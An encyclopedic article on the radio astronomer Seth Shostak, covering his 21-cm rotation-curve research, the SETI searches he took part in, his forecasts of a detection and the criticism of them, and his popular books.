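# Seth Shostak: radio astronomer, SETI Institute senior astronomer and science broadcaster

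## Education and research on hydrogen in galaxies

Seth Shostak (born 1943) is an American radio astronomer and science broadcaster, and senior astronomer at the SETI Institute. He studied physics at Princeton University, in the class of 1965, and earned a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology in 1972 with a thesis on hydrogen gas in three nearby galaxies. From the mid-1970s he spent about 13 years in Groningen, in the Netherlands. He moved to Silicon Valley in 1988 and since about 1991 has worked in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signals or other signs of technology beyond Earth. The SETI Institute, founded in 1984, is a nonprofit research organisation in Mountain View, California, and one of several organisations that do this work.

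According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2018), Shostak went from Caltech to the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Charlottesville, Virginia, where he became a research associate in 1972. He also lectured there to summer students on quasars, the star-like objects with very large redshifts (lecture notes, *Quasars*, 1972). In 1974 he left astronomy for a year to work as a systems analyst at Penn Central, a railway company in Philadelphia, before moving to Groningen. WCSJ2017's *Seth Shostak*, a biography for a conference of science journalists, describes his 13 years there as galaxy research at the university, but the CV lists eight years of research (1975 to 1983) and five with a computer animation company in the same city.

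### Hydrogen, radio dishes and rotation

A radio telescope is usually a metal dish that reflects radio waves from the sky onto a receiver. The most useful of these waves for studying galaxies come from hydrogen. A hydrogen atom has slightly more energy when the spins of its proton and electron point in the same direction than when they point in opposite directions. When the electron's spin flips to the opposite direction, the atom emits the difference in energy as a radio wave 21 centimetres long, which astronomers call the 21-cm line. The Dutch astronomer Hendrik van de Hulst predicted the line in 1944, and Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell detected it in the Milky Way in 1951 (Bosma 2016, *HI in the Outskirts of Nearby Galaxies*).

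Gas moving towards the observer shifts the line to a slightly shorter wavelength, and gas moving away shifts it to a longer one. A receiver with many narrow channels therefore sorts the gas by speed. In a spiral galaxy tilted to our line of sight, one side approaches and the other recedes. Astronomers use the shift at each point and the tilt of the disc to work out how fast the gas orbits at each distance from the centre. A graph of these speeds against distance is called a rotation curve.

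The finest detail a dish can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the dish, and 21 centimetres is a long wavelength. A dish 27 metres across therefore blurs together everything within a little under half a degree, which is almost the width of the full Moon and much larger than most galaxies appear.

Aperture synthesis gets round this by combining the signals of separate dishes. Two dishes at a given spacing respond to detail of one fineness in one direction. The direction changes as the Earth turns, and the fineness changes when astronomers alter the spacing. After enough combinations, a computer can assemble a map about as sharp as one from a single dish as wide as the largest spacing. Caltech had such an instrument, a pair of 27.4-metre dishes, at its Owens Valley Radio Observatory in California. In *Rotation and Masses of Galaxies as Determined by Single Spacing Interferometry*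 (1967), David Rogstad had used the pair at a fixed spacing of 100 feet to look for hydrogen in 79 galaxies, and had detected it in 30. A single spacing could not produce a map, but Rogstad went on to full synthesis and taught the method to Shostak. According to Bosma, the Caltech instrument was the first to reach the higher resolution routinely.

*Aperture Synthesis Study of Neutral Hydrogen in the Galaxies NGC 6946 and IC 342* (Rogstad, Shostak and Rots, 1972) is based on about 120 hours of observations of NGC 6946 and 40 of IC 342 with a two-dish interferometer. Both galaxies lie close to the plane of the Milky Way, where hydrogen in our own galaxy had confused earlier observers using single dishes. The Caltech group could include them because an interferometer barely responds to such a smooth foreground.

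### The thesis and the five spirals

In his thesis, *Aperture Synthesis Observations of Neutral Hydrogen in Three Galaxies* (1972), Shostak mapped two spirals, NGC 2403 and NGC 4236, and a small irregular galaxy, IC 10. The maps resolve details 2 arcminutes apart, about a fifteenth of the Moon's width, and differences in speed of 21 kilometres per second. A single dish would need to be about 350 metres across to show the same detail. The hydrogen was lumpy and extended about as far as the starlight. Its peaks lay close to the large clouds of glowing gas where hot young stars form and, in the two spirals, away from the centre. IC 10 looked much like the Small Magellanic Cloud, a companion of the Milky Way. In NGC 2403 Shostak also found gas departing from circular motion by about 10 kilometres per second, which agreed with the density-wave theory, in which spiral arms are a pattern that travels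 through the disc.

Shostak's lasting result is the shape of the rotation curves. In the solar system, nearly all the mass sits in the Sun, so the planets' orbital speed falls with the square root of distance, following Kepler's laws. Astronomers expected the same at the edge of a galaxy, where the light runs out, but had seldom been able to check. Faber and Gallagher (1979), in *Observed Rotation Curves*, report that the older optical curves typically stopped at 0.3 of the Holmberg radius (the distance at which a galaxy's light fades to a standard, very faint level), and that astronomers simply assumed the speed declined from there. Shostak obtained curves for NGC 2403 and NGC 4236, and neither had this Keplerian decline. He concluded that the mass of these galaxies is "considerably extended" and that their total masses are "poorly determined".

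He dedicated the thesis to "NGC 2403 and its inhabitants, to whom copies can be furnished at cost".

Rogstad and Shostak's *Gross Properties of Five Scd Galaxies as Determined from 21-Centimeter Observations* (September 1972) compared NGC 2403 with the spirals M33, M101, NGC 6946 and IC 342. All five belong to the class Scd, spirals with loose arms and small central bulges, and they proved closely alike. In each, 80 per cent of the observable hydrogen lies within the Holmberg diameter, and hydrogen makes up on average 11 per cent of the total mass there. Larger galaxies rotate proportionally faster. Because mass is proportional to the radius times the square of the speed, it grows as the cube of the radius, and one number is enough to characterise a galaxy of this kind.

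All five rotation curves were flat. Rogstad and Shostak concluded that the disc's ratio of mass to light must reach 20 times the Sun's at the Holmberg radius, the edge of the disc. Hydrogen made up only a ninth of the mass, too little to explain the high ratio.

### From a flat curve to a mass

The step from speed to mass is short. Gas on a circular orbit of radius r at speed v needs an inward acceleration of v²/r. Gravity supplies GM/r², where M is the mass inside the orbit and G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives

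M = v²r/G

This is exact for a sphere and a fair approximation for a disc. If v stays the same while r doubles, M must also double.

Suppose a galaxy's rotation speed holds steady at 130 kilometres per second, a round figure chosen for illustration and not measured in any of the five galaxies. The mass within 10 kiloparsecs of the centre (about 33,000 light-years) is then about 39 billion Suns, and the mass within 20 kiloparsecs is twice that, about 79 billion. If the mass had ended at 10 kiloparsecs, the speed at 20 would have dropped by a factor of the square root of two, to about 92 kilometres per second. The Owens Valley receiver could separate speeds 21 kilometres per second apart, so a drop of 38 would have been hard to miss.

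The formula gives a galaxy's mass only out to the farthest point where gas can be measured. Rogstad and Shostak therefore wrote that total masses extrapolated to infinite radius "are not known", and Rogstad and colleagues called any such extrapolation "very uncertain".

Rogstad and colleagues fitted NGC 6946 and IC 342 with the Brandt curve, a standard formula in which the rotation speed rises to a maximum and eventually falls off as Kepler's laws require. A shape number, n, sets how soon the speed falls, and they found it to be 1.0 ± 0.2 for both galaxies. Faber and Gallagher give the total mass in this model as (3/2)^(3/n) times v²r/G, with v and r taken at the maximum. The first factor rises from 2.8 at n = 1.2 to 4.6 at n = 0.8, so the error on n alone changes the total mass by about two thirds if the other quantities are held fixed. This calculation also assumes that the speed does fall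 beyond the measured region.

### Did the 1972 papers find dark matter?

Today the flat rotation curve is a textbook argument for dark matter, which gives off no light and can be detected only through its gravity. In an influential 1974 paper, the Princeton astrophysicists Jeremiah Ostriker, James Peebles and Amos Yahil argued that astronomers had underestimated the masses of ordinary galaxies by a factor of ten or more. They cited two papers for flat rotation curves, one by Morton Roberts and Arnold Rots and the other by Rogstad and Shostak (Bertone and Hooper, *A History of Dark Matter*, 2016).

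The Princeton group cited the Owens Valley work to support its claim that a galaxy's mass grows in proportion to radius from 20 to 500 kiloparsecs. At the distances Rogstad and colleagues used, the Holmberg radii of NGC 6946 and IC 342 are 28 and 26 kiloparsecs. The Owens Valley curves could therefore support the claim only near the inner end of that range, and the rest depended on other evidence, such as the motions of galaxies in pairs.

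De Swart, Bertone and van Dongen (2017) found in *How Dark Matter Came to Matter* that many flat rotation curves had been published by the early 1970s, but astronomers felt little urgency about them. They could still fit models with a Keplerian decline, and a Cambridge group had measured such a decline in the Andromeda galaxy. In the paper's account, cosmology changed this. Many theorists wanted a universe with enough matter to halt its own expansion, but the visible galaxies supplied about a hundredth of that, so astronomers began to treat flat curves as evidence of the missing mass. This explains the two-year delay better than timidity at Caltech would.

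In *Particle Dark Matter in the 1980s and 1990s* (2026), the cosmologist Michael Turner writes that the radio astronomers did not connect flat rotation curves with dark matter. He says this was because they and other astronomers did not always communicate well, and because radio telescopes took in such a wide patch of sky that the results were open to interpretation. He begins his account with observations of Andromeda in the late 1970s.

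The two abstracts from 1972 support about half of this. Shostak expected NGC 2403, M33 and M101 all to have mass-to-light ratios that "increase rapidly with radius", and Rogstad and Shostak quantified the increase. They had clearly seen that mass does not follow light towards the edge of a galaxy. But they did not propose in either abstract what the extra mass might be, or suggest that astronomers' inventory of matter was incomplete. They treated the total mass as a quantity they could not yet measure. Kenneth Freeman had gone further in 1970, writing that if the data for two galaxies were correct, these galaxies must contain undetected matter at least as massive as the part astronomers could detect. The complaint about the wide view also fits single dishes much better than an interferometer that resolves 2 arcminutes.

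Turner's verdict is not true of radio astronomers in general. Roberts (1975), in *The rotation curves of galaxies*, inferred mass-to-light ratios above 100 in the outer parts of galaxies and suggested that dim red dwarf stars could account for them. Physicists today would not call dwarf stars dark matter, but Bertone and Hooper note that the term then covered any material too faint to detect. In *The Road to Precision Cosmology* (2022), Turner himself had quoted the optical astronomers Vera Rubin and Kent Ford crediting Roberts and his collaborators with first calling attention to flat rotation curves.

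Albert Bosma, whose 1978 Groningen thesis did much to settle whether galaxies have flat rotation curves, gives Shostak the most generous credit. In an appendix to *Dark Matter in Galaxies*, Bosma describes finding Shostak's thesis in a library and reading that NGC 2403 has a flat curve and that its mass therefore rises in proportion to radius. "So he had it!" Bosma writes. He adds that it was only one galaxy, though a cleaner observation than Roberts's of Andromeda, where critics had argued that Roberts's single dish picked up stray signal from the bright inner disc. Bosma was an old acquaintance of Shostak and wrote the piece in 2003 at his request, for a conference newspaper that Shostak was editing, but the thesis abstract supports him on the flat curve.

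Later surveys were larger and reached further out. Bosma assembled rotation curves for 25 galaxies of many types, and in one, NGC 2841, traced hydrogen to about two and a half times the Holmberg radius. Rubin, Ford and Thonnard found flat optical curves in ten galaxies in *Extended Rotation Curves of High-Luminosity Spiral Galaxies* (1978). Their result became the famous one, although later analysts showed that most of Rubin's optical curves do not extend far enough to prove a need for dark matter. The same objection applies, perhaps less strongly, to the five galaxies of 1972, where most of the hydrogen stops near the edge of the visible light. Faber and Gallagher seem to have judged the early Owens Valley work fairly when they wrote in a 1979 review that it had "strongly hinted at" flat curves.

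### Groningen

Rogstad had moved from Owens Valley to Groningen before Shostak, and worked there for a few years from the late 1960s. By Bosma's account, Rogstad's study of M101 encouraged the younger staff to press for a temporary 21-cm receiver on the new Westerbork Synthesis Radio Telescope, a row of dishes in the north-east of the Netherlands. Its builders had not designed it for this purpose. Shostak joined the university's Kapteyn Astronomical Institute in 1975 and used Westerbork for most of the next decade.

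Shostak also tested whether the regularities of the five spirals held in a larger sample. For *An HI Study of Scd Galaxies* (1975), he measured the hydrogen spectrum of each of 46 Scd galaxies as a whole, without mapping it. Most of the spectra had two peaks, as expected from a flat rotation curve, because much of the gas orbits at the same top speed and its emission is concentrated at one wavelength on the approaching side and another on the receding side. The ratio of hydrogen to total mass varied between galaxies, probably by less than 50 per cent after he allowed for measurement errors.

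In *Integral properties of late-type galaxies derived from H I observations* (1978), Shostak extended the sample to 169 galaxies and a wider range of spiral types. He found four relations among mass, luminosity, size and rotation speed that hold regardless of type. He concluded that the discs of these galaxies essentially form a one-parameter sequence over at least five magnitudes, a factor of 100 in luminosity. Rogstad and Shostak had reached a similar conclusion about mass from five galaxies.

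He studied two objects for longer. One was Stephan's Quintet, a group of five galaxies that appear close together on the sky, one of which has a far smaller redshift than the other four. Astronomers who doubted that redshift is a reliable guide to distance often cited this mismatch. The publication list in the SETI Institute's *Seth Shostak* includes papers on the group's hydrogen from 1974 and, after he moved to Groningen, from 1980 and 1984, the last two on the high-redshift members. The other object was IC 10, a galaxy from his thesis and a difficult target that lies behind heavy dust. The first maps showed several peaks in its hydrogen and a large hole where the brightness fell to zero. Shostak thought the gas motions suggested rotation but could not derive a proper rotation curve. He returned to IC 10 with Hugo van Woerden in 1983 and with Evan Skillman in 1989, six years after leaving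 academic astronomy.

With Pieter van der Kruit he also studied spirals that lie almost face-on. Little of the rotation in such a disc is towards or away from us, so the Doppler shift mainly shows the gas moving up and down through the disc. The faster the gas moves for a given thickness, the stronger the gravity that holds it in, so the measurement can be used to estimate the disc's mass separately from that of whatever surrounds it. Their three papers of 1982 and 1984 covered NGC 3938, NGC 628 and NGC 1058.

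Shostak's interests had begun to broaden by June 1983, when he gave an after-dinner talk on extraterrestrial life at a Kapteyn Institute symposium on the Milky Way. In the blog post *Seth Shostak on SETI (1983)* (2011), a colleague who attended recalls that Shostak put a telephone on the stage with a cable leading upwards, in case anyone wanted to call. Shostak considers this his first real talk on the subject. He also made his first SETI observation with the Westerbork telescope.

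Shostak's work with images led him to leave the institute that year. Radio astronomers at Groningen had to turn tables of numbers into images, and in 1980 he and Ronald Allen had published a description of the Groningen Image Processing System. In 1983 he founded Digital Images Computer Animation, or DIGIMA, in Groningen and ran it until 1988. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists it among the first companies in the Netherlands to produce three-dimensional computer animation. In 1988 he received the Wubbo Ockels Award, a Dutch prize, for applying image processing to animation, and became a senior software engineer at Mira Technology in Los Altos, California.

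## Searching for signals and predicting a detection

While he was still in Groningen, Shostak used the Westerbork telescope to look for alien signals as well as hydrogen. In August 1981 he and Jill Tarter, an astronomer at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed it at the centre of the Galaxy for four hours, looking for a beacon that sweeps a beam around the sky like a lighthouse and so appears from Earth as a repeating flash. Others had already suggested the centre as a likely site for an advanced civilisation because raw materials are plentiful there, as Shostak and Tarter explain in *"SIGNAL" Search for Intelligence in the Galactic Nucleus with the Array of the Lowlands* (1985).

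Radio emission from the galactic centre can drown out an artificial signal in a single dish. Widely spaced dishes barely respond to emission spread over such a large area of sky, so Shostak and Tarter used only the 20 longest spacings at Westerbork, from 1.3 to 2.7 kilometres. They divided a narrow band around the 21-cm line into 63 channels and measured the brightness of 256 points on the sky in each channel at 512 successive moments. They then applied a Fourier transform, which sorts a varying signal by its periods. A beacon repeating every 40 seconds to half an hour would have produced evenly spaced peaks.

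They found no repeating signal, but only an enormous transmitter could have produced one they could detect. A beacon at the Galactic centre with a beam about one degree wide would have needed some 100 billion megawatts, thousands of times the power humanity uses. Even so, the search was about 200 times as sensitive as Ohio State University's survey of the whole sky, except to short pulses.

Shostak later took part in a second search of the Galactic centre (Sullivan, Wellington and colleagues (1996), *A Galactic center search for extraterrestrial intelligent signals*) and a search of the Small Magellanic Cloud. By then he was working in California, where he was for a time the SETI Institute's Public Programs Scientist and, by 2004, its senior astronomer. He was an observer on the Institute's main search, Project Phoenix, which Tarter directed. Barnett (2002), in *Postcard from Arecibo*, describes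 him in the control room there with two colleagues, during a three-week run of nights. He and Tarter split the shifts, according to a summary of a radio interview he gave that month (Art Bell Archive's *SETI* (2002)).

### How Project Phoenix examined a star

Congress cancelled NASA's search for signals in 1993. The SETI Institute used private donations to continue the part aimed at selected stars, which it ran as Project Phoenix from February 1995 to March 2004. The team borrowed time on large telescopes at Parkes in Australia, Green Bank in West Virginia and Arecibo in Puerto Rico. Tarter describes the target list in Counterbalance's *Targeted Search*: the nearest 100 stars of any type, every star then known to have planets, and Sun-like stars, preferably a few billion years old and without a companion star that might disturb a planet's orbit.

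For each star, the team worked through these steps:

1. They pointed the telescope at the star and recorded a slice of the radio spectrum. At Parkes a slice was 10 megahertz wide and took 138 or 276 seconds. The full range, from 1,200 to 3,000 megahertz, needed 180 slices, or roughly 7 to 14 hours per star.
2. A computer split the slice into channels about one hertz wide and measured the power in each, every second. Only transmitters produce such narrow signals. A sender who wants to be noticed would also do best to put all the power into one narrow channel, where it competes with the least noise.
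3. Software looked for steady or slowly pulsing signals, including ones whose frequency drifted. The Earth's rotation keeps changing the telescope's speed relative to a star, so a signal from deep space should drift. A signal with no drift comes from a transmitter that turns with the Earth.
4. The software compared the candidates with a list of known interference.
5. A second telescope, hundreds of miles away, looked for any candidate that was left. A transmitter near one site would not appear in the same way at the other.
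6. The observers turned the main telescope away from the star and back again. A real signal should vanish and return.

The team did not look for the digits of pi or any other message. Shostak (2009) wrote in *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?* that a typical observation produced about a dozen candidate signals, and that the team could usually tell within ten minutes whether one was terrestrial.

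A search may find nothing because its equipment is broken, so the team tested its system every day by listening for Pioneer 10, a NASA spacecraft 10 billion kilometres away with a transmitter of a few watts. Twice, the team failed to detect it, once because a clock in Australia had gained 21 seconds and once because someone in Britain had disconnected a power cord (*SETI Signal Detectors on the Allen Telescope Array*).

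At Parkes, the automatic follow-up eliminated all but a few dozen signals, and further tests showed that these were terrestrial too (SETI Institute's *Parkes, Australia 1996*). After more than 11,000 hours at the three sites, the team had examined about 800 stars out to 240 light-years and found nothing. They could have detected a transmitter about as powerful as a military airport radar. Tarter concluded only that "there wasn't a transmitter pointed our way when we looked" (Smithsonian's *Can We Hear Them Now*).

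### The false alarm of June 1997

On 24 June 1997 Tarter was at Green Bank, observing a faint red dwarf called YZ Ceti with the 43-metre dish. Its flares make it an unpromising place to look for life, but it is 12 light-years away and the team was checking every star within 15. That evening the Institute's chief executive called Shostak at home and told him to come to the office.

In Air & Space's *Aliens on Line 1*, Shostak recalls half a dozen sleepy people in front of a row of monitors that showed a signal millions of times narrower than a television broadcast. For hours, the signal disappeared when the dish moved off the star and returned when it moved back. A second telescope, in Georgia, would normally have settled the question, but it had been out of action for a few days. Shostak had little to do except watch, pace and take photographs.

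Towards morning the star set. The team considered asking an observatory in Europe or Australia to take over, but did not feel sure enough of the signal. Meanwhile John Dreher, one of the scientists, was comparing the signal's frequency with those of known spacecraft. By about midday he had identified it as telemetry from SOHO, a solar observatory operated by NASA and the European Space Agency.

SOHO is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun, so it crosses the sky at nearly the same rate as the stars, unlike a satellite in low orbit. The dish had picked up SOHO through a side lobe, a direction in which a dish is slightly sensitive even though it isn't pointed there.

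The observers already had evidence against the signal. One check had found it still present six arcminutes from the star, but in the excitement nobody took this in (Supercluster's *The History and Future of False Alarm SETI Signals*). Fourmilab's review of Shostak's book *Confessions of an Alien Hunter* adds that the signal's strength had not changed, whereas a signal from YZ Ceti should have faded as the dish turned away. This is awkward for a search that relies on turning the dish, because the signal passed the simple on-and-off test and failed only the finer one.

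SETI scientists had agreed in the 1980s to check any detection, tell the world, and send no reply without international approval. Shostak concluded that the agreement was of little practical use, because a *New York Times* reporter had telephoned him about the signal before the team had identified it.

### The forecast

Phoenix was slow because it relied on borrowed telescopes, and at Arecibo the team could examine only about 60 star systems a year. The Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, were therefore planning the Allen Telescope Array, 350 six-metre dishes in northern California that could search all year. It is named after Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who helped pay for it. Shostak expected it to cover about 1,000 systems a year at first and many more after upgrades (Woods (2003), in *Alien hunt in space may score by 2025*).

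He used this expected growth to predict when SETI would succeed. He presented the forecast at a congress in Bremen in October 2003 and published it in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2004, as *When Will We Detect the Extraterrestrials?* Its starting point is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

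N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that we might now detect. R\* is the rate at which stars form, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the number of planets per system that could support life. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life begins, becomes intelligent and invents a technology such as radio. L is the number of years a civilisation transmits. Astronomers can estimate the first two factors from observation, but the later ones are largely guesswork.

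Shostak took N to be between 10,000, Drake's figure, and a million, which he attributed to Carl Sagan. He therefore estimated that the nearest transmitter was between 200 and 1,000 light-years away. A rough calculation gives nearly the same range. If the Galaxy is a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, its volume is about 8 trillion cubic light-years. Dividing that evenly among a million civilisations gives each a cube about 200 light-years on a side, or about 920 if there are only 10,000.

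The prediction then depends on how soon telescopes can examine the suitable stars within that distance. Shostak assumed that search speed grows with computing power. Space Daily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* (2004) reported a version in which search speed doubles every 18 months until 2015, then every 36 months because transistors become harder to shrink. The resulting dates run from 2014 to 2027 (Shostak (2003), in *Alien life is not so far away*).

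### How much depends on the doubling time

In 2010 Shostak said that SETI had examined about 750 star systems and needed to examine about a million for a good chance of success. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total number examined keeps doubling. Going from 750 to a million, a 1,333-fold increase, would then take about 10.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years needed | Date, starting from 2010 |
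|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 16 | 2026 |
| 24 months | 21 | 2031 |
| 18 months until 2015, then 36 | 26 | 2036 |
| 36 months | 31 | 2041 |

If the count starts from where the search actually stood in 2010, the 2004 paper's schedule therefore leads to a detection in about 2036, nine years after the end of Shostak's original range.

His 2009 talk at Caltech raises a further doubt. He assumed there that the 18-month doubling would last at least another couple of decades, with no slowdown in 2015, yet his last date was still 2027. He gave 2023 for the writer Isaac Asimov's estimate of 670,000 civilisations, and 2027 for Drake's estimate of 10,000. Drake's figure requires searching about 67 times as many stars, which would take six doublings, or nine years at 18 months each, but Shostak allowed four. Steady doubling cannot explain so short a gap, although a sudden jump due to new telescopes might.

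### Shuch's objection

Paul Shuch, who ran the SETI League, a separate organisation in New Jersey, had heard the Bremen talk. He accepted that one can extrapolate computing power and the number of stars surveyed. But in *When Will We Achieve Contact?* he wrote that the date of contact also depends on other civilisations, about which we know nothing. They may be numerous but seldom use radio. He also suspected that the Institute had made the prediction because it needed money for the Allen array, and investors like to know when to expect a return.

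Shostak acknowledged the main gaps himself. In a passage that Shuch quotes from the 2004 paper, he wrote that he had not considered how powerful the transmitters are or what share of the time they are on, and had assumed that all N of them are detectable. These omissions greatly affect his prediction. A transmitter just detectable at 240 light-years, where Phoenix stopped, would have to be 17 times as powerful to be detected at 1,000. If only one transmitter in a hundred is on and pointing our way during an observation, astronomers must search a hundred times as many stars. That requires another 6.6 doublings, or 20 years at 36 months each.

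Shostak replied that he had used the SETI research community's own assumptions and wanted to improve on predictions made by "gut feeling". This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't answer Shuch, because assumptions shared by a community can still be guesses. Shuch had softened his criticism by 2006. In *When Will We Reach India?*, he called the method sound if one grants the assumptions, and compared Shostak to Columbus promising to reach India in sixty days.

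The blog post *Seth Shostak and the Odds of SETI Success* (2017) points out that anyone who expects a detection within two decades must also expect a signal to arrive in that time, and probably believes one is arriving already. If the nearest transmitter is 200 to 1,000 light-years away, the signal must have left centuries ago.

An older argument, from the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that a civilisation could colonise the Galaxy in tens of millions of years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age, so if others existed they should be here. Shostak thinks their absence from one place is too little evidence for that conclusion. He said at Caltech that bears exist even though there are none in his backyard, where they have had plenty of time to arrive.

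### From 2027 to 2035

In Bremen, Shostak bet everyone in the audience a cup of coffee that SETI would succeed within two dozen years, or by 2027. He made the same bet at Caltech in 2009, counting the two dozen years from that date. At a convention in Santa Clara in August 2010, he spoke of finding E.T. within 25 years, or by 2035 (Moskowitz (2010), in *Proof of Aliens Could Come Within 25 Years, Scientist Says*).

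Shostak broadened his prediction from a signal to any life beyond Earth when he testified before the science committee of the US House of Representatives on 21 May 2014. His written statement, *Using Radio in the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, opens with intelligent beings, but he also told the committee that the existence of any life beyond Earth was unproven and that this would change within the lifetime of everyone in the room (*We'll Find Alien Life in This Lifetime, Scientists Tell Congress* (2014)). He described three ways of finding it, one of which is to look for microbes or their remains. The Space Reporter's *Chance of finding extraterrestrial life is 'good,' astronomers tell Congress* (2014) quotes him giving a date only for life in our own solar system: within 20 years, "depending on the financing".

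This prediction is much easier to fulfil. At Caltech he had called the three methods a horse race in which each had a roughly equal chance, so a forecast that covers all of them can come true without any radio signal. The Moore's law argument supports only the search for signals. He was still making that argument in 2014, when he predicted in *Popular Mechanics* that SETI would succeed within two decades (Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Faster computers will find aliens* (2014)).

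In October 2017, when the Bremen bet had ten years left, Shostak retold it to a conference of science journalists. He said they could not lose, because they would get either a signal to talk about or a cup of coffee (Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out*).

In November 2026 he bet another cup of coffee that "we will find evidence for ET" before 2035 (Garkoti (2026), in *SETI scientist Seth Shostak is confident 'we will find evidence'*). Garkoti and the headline take "ET" to mean extraterrestrial life, but Shostak usually means intelligent aliens. In the same interview he said they may be found before microbes because their transmitters can be heard from much further away. The wording of the bet allows either meaning. His original bet, which has about a year left, set a deadline of 2027. Between 2003 and 2010 he moved the deadline to 2033 and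 then to 2035, and it has stayed close to that since.

### What astronomers had searched by 2026

The Allen Telescope Array, the telescope behind the forecast, has 42 dishes instead of the planned 350. In 2010 the Institute still hoped to raise $35 million for the rest (Mountain View Voice), and Shostak expected the array to be able to scan hundreds of thousands of stars by 2015. By the end of 2015, the Institute had used it to observe about 9,300 stars.

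That number allows a rough test of the optimistic end of the forecast. Shostak estimated that finding a signal would require examining a million star systems if there are 10,000 civilisations. If there are a million civilisations, a hundredth as many systems, or about 10,000, should be enough. The Institute has examined close to that many without finding a signal. But a search that should find one transmitter on average will find none about 37 per cent of the time, even if every transmitter is detectable. The lack of a signal is therefore only weak evidence against there being a million civilisations, and almost no evidence about whether there are 10,000.

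Other groups have added far more data. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner put $100 million into Breakthrough Listen, a programme to survey the million nearest stars. It has used the Parkes and Green Bank telescopes and, more recently, the Very Large Array in New Mexico (*SETI@home* (2025)). Star counts from different projects are hard to add up, however, because a telescope may cover a wide range of frequencies for one star and a narrow one for another. Sky surveys take in many more stars than Phoenix did but spend less time on each.

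Volunteers' home computers analysed data from Arecibo for SETI@home and produced 12 billion detections. Over ten years the project's scientists reduced these to about a million candidates and then to 100, which they have been checking with FAST, a 500-metre dish in China. David Anderson, a co-founder of the project, told EarthSky that he did not expect any of them to be extraterrestrial.

The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues have estimated how little of the possible range of places, frequencies and signal strengths astronomers have searched. Wright also warns against concluding that the search is hopeless, because astronomers would need to cover the whole range only to prove that it contains no signals, and it may contain many (Centauri Dreams' *Into the Cosmic Haystack* (2018)). This supports Shostak's case for continuing to search, but not a prediction of a detection by any particular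 date.

Shostak said at Caltech that if a generation passed without a detection, something was "very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions". But in *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?*, he allows until the second half of the century for a detection, and even then he would change the search strategy before concluding that nobody is there.

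## Books, radio and other work for the public

By 2009 Shostak was doing "a bit of research and a lot of outreach", according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Between 1998 and 2009 he published his first two popular books, as well as a textbook and a partly autobiographical account of SETI. He has also co-hosted a weekly science programme on American radio for more than two decades.

### *Sharing the Universe* and *Cosmic Company*

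Shostak wrote *Sharing the Universe* (1998) for people who know aliens mainly from the cinema. Its nine chapters run from possible life in the solar system through the bodies, abilities and motives of aliens to the search for signals and what would happen "When E.T. Calls" (Amazings, *Book Review*). According to Klaes (1998, *Book Review*), Shostak usually opens a chapter with a film or television series and then explains why events would probably not go that way. Film aliens come to steal Earth's water, for example, though they could find almost any material in abundance elsewhere in the Galaxy. Shostak also argues that nobody could keep a real detection secret, citing the 1997 false alarm, which reached the press within twelve hours.

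Klaes, a regional coordinator for the SETI League, approved of the films because most people learn their science from the screen anyway. He asked only for more pictures, preferably in colour. Publishers Weekly's review, *Sharing the Universe*, praised the science but criticised the "plugs for the institute" and the amount of speculation about artificial intelligence in space. Bortz, in a review also titled *Sharing the Universe*, forgave the speculation but objected to Frank Drake's foreword and to the history of the SETI Institute, in which Shostak and Drake, then his boss, praise each other in words better suited to a funding proposal. The two reviews share whole sentences, so one reviewer probably wrote both.

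Shostak wrote *Cosmic Company* (2003) with Alex Barnett, who was programme director at Britain's National Space Centre and presented a space programme on the BBC (World of Books' *Cosmic Company*). The book covers much the same ground in 168 pages and seven chapters, one of them on the Drake equation, and has the colour pictures that Klaes had wanted. *Astronomy Now* recommended it for "an enquiring 10 or 12 year old" or an adult looking for a quick introduction. The bookseller NHBS quotes this and several other reviews, all favourable, though booksellers tend to select favourable ones.

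### The textbook

*Life in the Universe* is a textbook on astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. The first edition came out in 2003, when colleges were only beginning to teach the subject. Shostak wrote that edition with Jeffrey Bennett, an astrophysicist and full-time textbook author, and the planetary scientist Bruce Jakosky. Bennett writes in *Life in the Universe* that readers need only a basic high-school education. Many of the students who use the book are taking the course to meet a science requirement. Labyrinth Books recommends the fifth edition for a one-semester introductory course.

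The course has four parts:

| Part | Chapters | What students learn |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1–3 | The old debate about other worlds, how science works, the history of the universe |
| Life on Earth | 4–6 | Earth's geology and climate, cells and heredity, the origin and evolution of life |
| Life in the solar system | 7–10 | Mars, the moons of the outer planets, what keeps a planet habitable |
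| Life among the stars | 11–13 | Planets of other stars, SETI, interstellar travel and the Fermi paradox |

Students using *Life in the Universe* learn what life on Earth needs before they ask whether Mars or a moon of Jupiter could supply it. SETI comes late in the book and takes up about 34 of its roughly 470 pages, according to Barnes & Noble's contents list for the 5th edition.

Each chapter from the second on ends with an example of science at work, such as Martian meteorites in the chapter on Mars and UFO reports in the one on SETI. The mathematics is in optional boxes, one of which estimates the distance between signalling societies. Shostak used the same kind of estimate in his forecast of a detection. Every chapter also has a box on a film, from *War of the Worlds* to *The Martian*. The film boxes look like Shostak's idea, given how he wrote *Sharing the Universe*, but he shares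 credit for the whole text with his co-authors.

Princeton University Press published the fifth and latest edition in August 2022. Bennett and Shostak wrote it with Nicholas Schneider and Meredith MacGregor (Bennett, Shostak and colleagues (2022), in *Life in the Universe, 5th Edition*). Teachers can also use Codon Learning's *Life in the Universe*, an online course that follows the book.

### *Confessions of an Alien Hunter*

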